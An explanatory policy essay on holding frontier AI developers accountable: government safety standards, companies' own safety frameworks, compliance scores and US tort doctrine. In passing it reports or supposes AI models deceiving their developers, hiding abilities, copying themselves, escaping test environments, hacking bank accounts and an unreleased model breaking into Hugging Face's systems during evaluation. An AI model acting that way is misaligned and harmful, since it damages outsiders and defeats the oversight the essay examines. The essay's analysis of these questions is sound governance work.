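# Government safety standards, company self-governance and the accountability of frontier AI developers

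## What does it mean to hold a frontier AI developer to account?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single such model can write software, draft a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment. Few companies train these models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates of who uses the world's AI chips, covers five developers. Until recently, these companies answered mainly to safety rules they had written themselves. Governments have now begun to set safety standards, and people who want the companies to be accountable disagree about whether those standards will help.

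Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", so they usually define frontier developers by computing power. Under SB 53, a California law of 2025, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The computing threshold is rough because computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*.

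The harms at issue range from a chatbot giving a bad answer to somebody who is thinking of suicide to catastrophes. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had catastrophic dangers in mind when they defined frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*: a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, enables cyberattacks on a catastrophic scale, or escapes human control by deceiving people. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with the help of a model that the company released without proper safeguards. The developer is plausibly at fault in all three, but in the third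 somebody else committed the crime, and courts in different US states could well disagree about how much the developer is to blame.

### Who answers, to whom, and for what

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and more useful here than the loose sense in which politicians and companies use the word, often to mean little more than good behaviour.

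Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that people commonly call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because there may be no one entitled to question the developer about it. A developer that posts a long safety report on its website is being transparent, which helps whoever later judges the company, but without such a judge there is no accountability. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not follow every time and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman with no power to punish, for example, can still start a process that ends in punishment.

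Bovens allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, and he mentions voluntary audits. So a developer that invites outside auditors can still be accountable, but it may be free to cancel the audit or withhold the findings when they are bad.

Bovens was writing about European officials, but later work has applied the idea to AI and extended it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm deserve a place in the forum, with the power to demand an explanation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes the standard of judgement part of the definition. Accountability exists only if there is an actor, a forum, standards, a process for giving an account, and implications. On that view, a safety standard meets one of five requirements, and even an excellent one does not create accountability if the legislature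 gives nobody the power to question the company about it.

At least four forums could hold a frontier developer to account, including regulators and courts. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, but it may lack the expertise to know what to ask for. A court can order a company to compensate its victims, and in the United States a person who sues can usually force the other side to hand over internal records. But the victim first has to know that an AI system was involved. If a thief uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out about the model. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, notes that people may fail to bring a good claim because they cannot find out what happened.

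An insurer can ask about safety practices before it sells cover, and it can charge more or refuse. But it will worry mainly about losses the developer would have to pay for, so the pressure it applies depends on liability law. The public can complain, cancel subscriptions and follow the news. Bovens would count bad publicity as a consequence, but the public cannot make a company answer questions.

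A company can therefore become more accountable to one forum while becoming less accountable to another. SB 53 is a small example. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but private parties have no right to sue over breaches of the law's other provisions, according to the law firm Steptoe in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Companies answer to the state for those breaches.

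### Three forms of standard

A government standard can control what a company does, what results it gets, or how it manages itself. For a frontier developer the three might look like this:

- A rule prescribing a measure: when a user asks for instructions on self-harm, the chatbot must give the number of a crisis line.
- A rule setting a result: in a specified test, the model must refuse at least 999 of 1,000 requests for help with a chemical weapon.
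- A rule requiring management: the developer must identify the dangers its models pose, write a plan for testing and controlling them, follow the plan and keep it up to date.

The first example comes from *Leashes, not guardrails* by Coglianese and Crum (2025), who nonetheless think regulators should rely mainly on the third form. In their view, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for a regulator to specify the right measures in advance. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable will not stop a model from discriminating if it can get much the same information from postal codes. Results are also hard to specify. A regulator can sensibly require an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same test as any other brake, but a general-purpose model has no single job to test.

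Coglianese and Crum also cite evidence from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and illness from contaminated food declined after food companies had to adopt safety plans. These results are encouraging, but researchers could measure the pollution and the illnesses, while nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

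The form of a standard also affects what it means to comply. Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles last longer but are harder to enforce. Under management rules, the company writes much of the content itself. Its legal duty may amount to following its own safety framework, which lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The regulator therefore needs the power to judge a framework inadequate, because if it checks only that the framework exists and was followed, the company is still governing itself, now with official approval.

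### Rules before harm, liability after it

Standards of this kind, which lawyers call *ex ante* rules, apply before anyone gets hurt. A company can be fined for breaking one even if nothing has gone wrong. Liability applies *ex post*, when someone who has suffered harm sues and a court decides whether the company must pay. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful in advance.

Rules impose costs up front, and the Institute for Law & AI observes that passing them requires some social agreement about how large the risks are, which is lacking for AI. Liability does not require that agreement, but it takes effect only after an injury, and often only after years of litigation.

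Most liability for accidents rests on negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would. If the worm in the first invented case escaped because the researchers skipped an ordinary precaution, the company was probably negligent. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably join the list, but note that courts are reluctant to add to it.

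Four other terms recur in the argument over standards. A compliance defence is the argument that a company is not liable, or not to blame, because it met the applicable standard. By default, US courts give that argument some weight but don't treat it as conclusive. A safe harbour is a rule by which the legislature makes it conclusive, or nearly so, for some class of claims if the company meets set conditions. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, and it sometimes removes the right to sue under state law as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta argued for federal preemption of state AI rules that year, on the ground that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with and would hinder innovation. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the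 public. This can happen gradually, and without corruption, if an agency depends on companies for its information and recruits from them.

### The case that standards create accountability

A company that writes its own safety rules can rewrite them when they become expensive to follow. It also decides what the rules mean, whether it has broken them and what happens if it has. The company may be sincere about the rules, and they may influence its staff, but outsiders cannot rely on them to bind the company.

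A frontier AI developer has reasons to relax its own safety standards. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not the developer's customers or shareholders, so the developer has too little financial incentive to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, because a company has less reason to stay careful when it sees a careless competitor get ahead. Schuett and colleagues also argue that if these systems are going to transform society, elected governments should have a say in how companies build them.

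Under an outside standard, the company can no longer change the requirements by itself, somebody has authority to ask questions, and breaches carry a penalty. The standard can also help victims, since courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence. People inside the industry have accepted much of this. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but concluded that it would probably not be enough without government enforcement.

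### The case that standards destroy it

Without a standard, a careful engineer has to keep asking what could go wrong and whether the company has done enough about it. Once there is a standard, the company can instead ask whether it has completed the required steps. When it has, it may stop, because any further precaution costs money and earns no legal credit.

If something goes wrong after a company has met the official standard, the company can tell the regulator that it did what the regulator asked. It can also tell the public that the government found its methods acceptable, which shifts some of the blame to the government. In court, it can offer a compliance defence. Instead of showing that the company was careless, the victim must now in effect show that the official standard was inadequate, which is much harder for one injured person to prove.

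These problems can arise without bad faith, but bad faith makes them worse. Companies know more about their models than regulators do, so they will have a lot of influence over the wording of any standard they later invoke. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) documents how Anthropic and OpenAI both described the science of AI evaluation as "nascent" when responding to governments, and how Anthropic's chief executive gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". They may well have been right. But if the science is that young, a standard adopted now will contain mistakes, and complying with it should not give a company much protection. The NTIA report quotes a similar warning from The Future Society about "liability-washing", in which companies might commission outside audits to escape liability. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* (Willems, 2026) points out that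 regulation can loosen the rules as well as tighten them, for example by creating a safe harbour for companies that meet a narrow standard.

Much of the first argument concerns the regulator as a forum, while the second is largely about courts and victims, so both could be true of the same law. They conflict over whether compliance should end the inquiry. A legislature can adopt a standard without restricting lawsuits, and then the legal half of the second argument loses most of its force. The half about behaviour inside the company still applies, because people also stop at minimums for reasons other than law.

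### What self-governance has going for it

The developers' own rules have three advantages. Developers understand the technology best. They can also change a safety test within days, while a legislature may need years, and numbers written into law become outdated. Epoch AI found that any fixed threshold of training compute will eventually cover a large number of models unless lawmakers keep raising it. A company that sets its own rules can also go well beyond what any government would be willing to require of the whole industry.

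The first two advantages are good reasons to let companies draft the rules, but weak reasons to let them be the only judges of whether they followed those rules. Schuett and colleagues explicitly separate these roles. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators, who would struggle to write detailed rules, are better placed to assess what the companies have done. As for the third advantage, companies can still exceed a legal minimum. Competition with rivals who stop at the minimum might discourage them, but those rivals would presumably do no better without one.

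### Aviation, drugs and nuclear power

Because AI standards are so new, people who argue about them compare AI with older industries. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that those about domestic safety often discuss aviation and pharmaceuticals too. All three industries are appealing comparisons because a mistake can kill many people, and a specialist agency can keep a product or plant out of use until the company has shown that it is safe enough. They also have long histories of accidents and lawsuits, so one can check how official approval affected a company's accountability afterwards.

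The comparison fits AI badly in some respects, including speed. An aircraft design stays in service for decades and a regulator can spend years examining it, whereas frontier developers release new models every few months. Hatz's survey also notes that AI is software, which is harder to inspect than a reactor, and that private companies dominate the field, which did not begin with a state programme as nuclear energy did.

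Measuring safety is a bigger problem, at least for accountability. Aviation regulators can count crashes per million flights, and drug regulators can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not. People can dispute the results in both cases, but they roughly agree on what is in dispute. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety, and people disagree even about which dangers are real, so a company's compliance with a standard is much weaker evidence of how safe its product was.

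A catastrophe caused by a frontier model might do more damage than its developer could pay for. The threat of damages cannot deter a company from risking a loss that large, because the company can lose no more than it owns. Nuclear power is the closest of the three in this respect, since a reactor accident can also exceed the operator's means. Nuclear law has often responded by directing claims to the operator, limiting the total and requiring insurance or a government guarantee. Some scholars want to adapt that arrangement for AI, but insurers would have to price the risk with very little loss history to work from.

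## Do companies keep the safety rules they write for themselves?

Frontier developers appear to keep many of their routine safety promises, such as running tests and publishing reports. They have been less reliable about promises that could force them to hold back a model. More than once, a company has rewritten such a promise before it had to be kept. This leaves anyone who was relying on the promise in much the same position as if the company had broken it.

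### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model becomes able to do some dangerous thing, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. The dangerous ability is called a capability threshold. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are called "critical capability levels".

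The company then tests the model. It might ask the model difficult laboratory questions, or check whether novices with the model do better at a task than novices with only the internet. Poor performance does not prove that the model is harmless, because the testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities. Google DeepMind allows for this by setting alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches the dangerous level.

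If the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the company adds safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), control which trusted users can bypass them, and reward outsiders who find a way past them. It also promises to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level.

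The final step is deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make that decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal review bodies.

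Exceptions mostly go through the same people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve a risk assessment only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies' models already create. Executives need the board's approval to change the policy, but they only have to consult the Trust. In Bovens's terms, a board is a forum that can question and dismiss executives, but it is still part of the company, and no outsider can make it question them.

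All three companies have also reserved some freedom to do less on safety if their rivals do less, so each company's promise depends partly on the actions of companies that aren't bound by it.

### What Anthropic changed

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

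On a web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the failures it found when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic thought the resulting danger was minimal, and it deserves some credit for publishing the list voluntarily. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six because it had found that rushing made the tests worse. That is a good reason, but the change also relaxed a deadline that the company had missed.

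Anthropic then made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next danger level by the time it had built models at the current one, which it now considered needlessly complex. In May, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from users who tricked the model than from thieves, and that few employees could steal it anyway. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The argument may be sound, but when a company relaxes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the rule for a good reason or because it was convenient.

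The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of other companies from those it thought the whole industry should take, and declined to commit to the industry list on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

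The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the danger, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The policy doesn't require a delay if some competitors are close behind and careless. This looks like the most probable case, and it is the one in which a promise to stop would have been hardest to keep.

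Anthropic also made changes in 2026 that commit it more firmly to explaining its decisions, although it is now less bound to make any particular decision. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and shares the full versions with at least 200 employees. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Each year Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

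This arrangement came under some strain in autumn 2026. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of improvement into one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold to be met. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

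METR's review is good evidence that outside scrutiny can work. Anthropic gave METR confidential data and the right to say whether redactions had affected its findings, and METR published a disagreement with the company. The review is weaker evidence that thresholds can work, because informed people could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed this one. Anthropic had redefined the threshold in April and again in July, and conceded in the policy's change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

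Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is a serious step for a company with strong competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and the policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit.

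### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. It would instead address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

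The clause about rivals does loosen the rules, but the change on high-risk models is smaller than it sounds. The old framework graded a model after taking its safeguards into account. The new one grades the model's abilities first and then requires safeguards, so a model could be "medium" under the old rules and "high" under the new ones without being any more dangerous.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the update aimed to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and to strengthen the requirements for reducing them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better organised, but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only dangers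 that somebody has already named and can measure.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some work, including about two weeks of training, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and therefore required stronger safeguards.

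These events can be read in the framework's favour, because OpenAI had written down a danger level years earlier and slowed down, at some cost, when a model approached it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. But the article also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that applies protections according to estimated ability fails when the estimate is too low, and the company that makes the estimate would also pay for the protections.

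OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, just as its models were reaching the framework's highest levels. The text may well need updating, since most of it dates from 2023. Who will apply the rules is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is correct.

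Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added requirements. In September 2025 the company introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models, reasoning that a model can do damage before release.

In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the safety rules it wrote for itself. In May 2026, it published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, a category close to persuasion but not identical to it.

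### Scoring the promises

Several groups have tried to measure how well companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government, beginning in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and research on social harms. They broke the promises down into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

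The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, publishes an AI Safety Index based on public information and a survey of the companies. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower. No company scored above a D on preparing for a possible loss of human control over advanced AI.

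In the same month, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would stop development.

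*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. His test for accountability is stricter than those of the other scorers because it requires an independent forum and a record of enforcement, and a company cannot meet either requirement with good documents.

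The White House study could count only what companies had disclosed, so a zero for protecting weights might mean poor security, or excellent security that the company keeps secret to avoid helping thieves. The framework scores measure the quality of a company's plan, not whether the company follows it. A company can raise its score by writing a better document, and nobody who graded OpenAI's document could have learned from it that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

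Low scores reliably show that a company has not given outsiders enough information to judge it, while high scores show less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more would not solve this lack of information, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors who can see internal records and interview staff, but they think audits that could rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible.

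### Lessons from chemicals and clean air

Researchers who study factories have an advantage over those who study AI. US law requires many factories to report the toxic chemicals they release, so researchers can check what happened after a company promised to behave better.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the chemical industry was very low. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. Outsiders did not check whether members complied, and those that didn't faced no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, comparing each one's toxic pollution with an estimate of what was normal for its size and industry. Members of Responsible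 Care improved more slowly than non-members, and dirtier companies had been more likely to join. King and Lenox suspected that without sanctions, poor performers could use membership as cover.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that joining raised toxic pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study of the same programme, they found that joining reduced accidents by more than half. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its workers, while most of the damage from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-governance works best where the company would bear the loss itself. An AI developer might bear the loss from theft of its model or an embarrassing product failure, but much less of the harm to outsiders.

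*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep a promise to police themselves. It covers US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations under a federal programme in exchange for lower penalties. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor compliance record.

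These results suggest that companies are less likely to keep a promise made under direct threat from a regulator than one made freely, which is evidence against the view that they behave only when threatened. But companies also kept voluntary promises more often where inspectors were around, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. Their finding about poor compliers is also a problem for AI policy, since voluntary rules seem to do least for the companies that most need to change. The nuclear industry's system of peer review is often cited as a success, but it operated alongside a regulator that could shut a plant down.

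### Is there any self-governance without a threat?

The best defence of voluntary rules comes from people who follow them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the history of safety frameworks fits it reasonably well. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. No law required the early frameworks, and a dozen companies now have one.

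Defenders of self-governance can also point to the pauses of 2026 and to goals that companies met. In February, Anthropic set itself a goal for January 2027 of finding weaknesses in its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal. It graded the result itself, but it had at least published the goal and the deadline beforehand.

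It is hard to find a period when these companies faced no outside threat. They wrote the early frameworks while governments were holding summits and drafting bills. GovAI notes that the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law. OpenAI's pauses followed a break-in at another company, and Anthropic's came in the same month that it was filing documents with the US securities regulator. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the companies would have behaved as well if left alone.

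Anthropic does not claim that voluntary rules are enough. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei goes further in his essay and calls for legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

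## Does meeting a government standard protect a company in court?

Most US courts give a company some credit for following a government standard, but a jury can still find the company negligent. A company that breaks the standard is in a much worse position, because many courts treat the breach as negligence in itself.

Compliance can also defeat a claim completely, usually because a legislature has provided for it or because the lawsuit would conflict with a federal decision. Whether an AI safety law protects developers from lawsuits will therefore depend a good deal on how it is drafted, as well as on how strict its standard is.

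### Why a standard is usually a minimum

As early as 1892, in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, the US Supreme Court held that a jury could find a railway negligent even though it had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing. According to Geistfeld's *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014), the Court reasoned that legislators cannot decide in advance how much care every crossing will need. A crossing on a blind bend, for instance, might need more than the statute requires.

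The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, later put the rule into its Restatements, which are summaries of US common law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. If the product meets the rule, the court takes that into account but can still find it defective. The lawyers' guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes US law in much the same way.

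Lawyers call the rule about breaches "negligence per se". Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect that class of victim. A reasonable effort to comply counts as an excuse. California's version is slightly weaker. The California Court of Appeal explained in *Hull v. Safeway, Inc* (2007) that a breach creates a presumption of negligence, and that the victim must also show that the breach caused the injury.

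An AI developer that files a safety report two weeks late has broken the law, but the delay probably didn't injure anyone. If the developer skips a legally required test that would have revealed the danger that later hurt someone, the victim has a much better case.

The rule can look lopsided because judges trust the legislature's standard enough to condemn a company for breaking it, but not enough to clear a company for following it. Critics made this point in the 1980s, and in 1991 a study for the American Law Institute recommended giving more weight to compliance, partly because agencies have expertise that juries lack. Schwartz (1997) notes in *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* that the drafters of the products Restatement declined to follow that advice, a decision she considers generally wise.

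Geistfeld argues that courts defer to the legislature equally in both situations, but that most safety rules settle only part of the question before the court. In a negligence case, a company is at fault for omitting a precaution if the precaution's burden, B, is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. That harm is the probability of an injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L, so the test is whether B < PL.

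Suppose a safeguard for an AI model would cost $10 million and prevent expected losses of $6 million from cyberattacks and $7 million from fraud. A regulator responsible only for cyberattacks would be right not to require it, because it costs more than the $6 million in cyberattack losses it would prevent. A court has to count the fraud too, which brings the prevented losses to $13 million, more than the safeguard costs. The company can therefore be negligent for omitting the safeguard even though the regulator made no mistake.

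If the regulator had considered both dangers and still rejected the safeguard as too expensive, the company would have a much stronger defence. The products Restatement allows a court to treat compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and resulted from a thorough and expert process. Even then, the defence weakens if someone invents a better precaution, an old one becomes cheaper, or people discover a new danger. These changes happen quickly in AI, so a detailed standard that meets the Restatement's conditions when it is adopted might no longer meet them a year later.

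The company also has to prove that the regulator settled the whole question. Courts start by presuming that it didn't, and Geistfeld thinks this is sensible because even well-established agencies rarely have the staff to study every risk of every product. Any new AI regulator is likely to have the same limitation.

States differ on how much compliance helps a company in court. In Colorado, a product that meets government safety rules is presumed not to be defective, though the victim can prove otherwise. In Pennsylvania, Justice Mundy (2023), announcing the judgment of the state's highest court, concluded that a manufacturer in a strict product liability case cannot tell the jury that its product met government or industry standards. Elsewhere, judges have sometimes ended a case before trial because they found the evidence of compliance so persuasive. Primerus, a network of law firms, cites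 a federal case in Virginia in which compliance with a private technical standard was enough. A frontier developer has users in every state, so the same record of compliance could help its defense a great deal in some courts and not at all in others.

### Industry custom is not a full defence either

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and a barge from each tow sank. The tugs had no radio receivers. With radios, they would have heard a weather warning in time to shelter in the Delaware Breakwater, which they had passed the previous night. Few tug owners supplied radios then, so the company had done roughly what others in the business did.

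In *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the Second Circuit held a tug company responsible for sailing without radios, even though carrying them was not standard practice in the industry. The court reasoned that what an industry normally does is often a good guide to what is reasonable, but an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. It held that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

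If an AI company defends itself by pointing to its competitors' practices, an opposing lawyer could argue that the whole industry is lagging and cite the low scores that researchers gave developers' safety frameworks in 2025.

The argument worked against the tug owners because radios were cheap and reliable and would clearly have helped. People harmed by AI will sometimes be able to make a similar case, for instance if a developer left out an ordinary filter. But there is no proven precaution against some of the worst dangers, such as a model that deceives its developer, so it would be hard to persuade a jury that a company was careless for not taking one.

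### When federal law blocks the lawsuit

A company would often rather argue that federal law preempts a claim than that it complied with a government standard. Compliance is only evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. If federal law preempts the claim, the judge must dismiss it, however careless the company was. Preemption may be express, when Congress writes it into a statute, or implied, when a state-law claim would conflict with federal law even though Congress didn't address the conflict.

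Two car cases show how much implied preemption can depend on a regulator's reasons. Alexis Geier suffered severe injuries in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag, and she argued that Honda should have fitted one. At the time, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 let manufacturers choose among several devices that protect people automatically, including airbags and automatic seat belts, and introduce them gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, in part to encourage better designs and win public acceptance, and a duty under local law to install airbags would have frustrated that plan.

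In 2002, Thanh Williamson died in a collision while sitting in the middle of a Mazda minivan, wearing only a lap belt. Her husband and daughter had lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. A later version of the same federal standard let manufacturers choose either type of belt for seats like hers, so Mazda relied on *Geier*. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court unanimously allowed the family's lawsuit to proceed. The department had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats would be worth the cost, not because it particularly wanted manufacturers to keep choosing. The Court reasoned that if a judgement about cost were enough to block lawsuits, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

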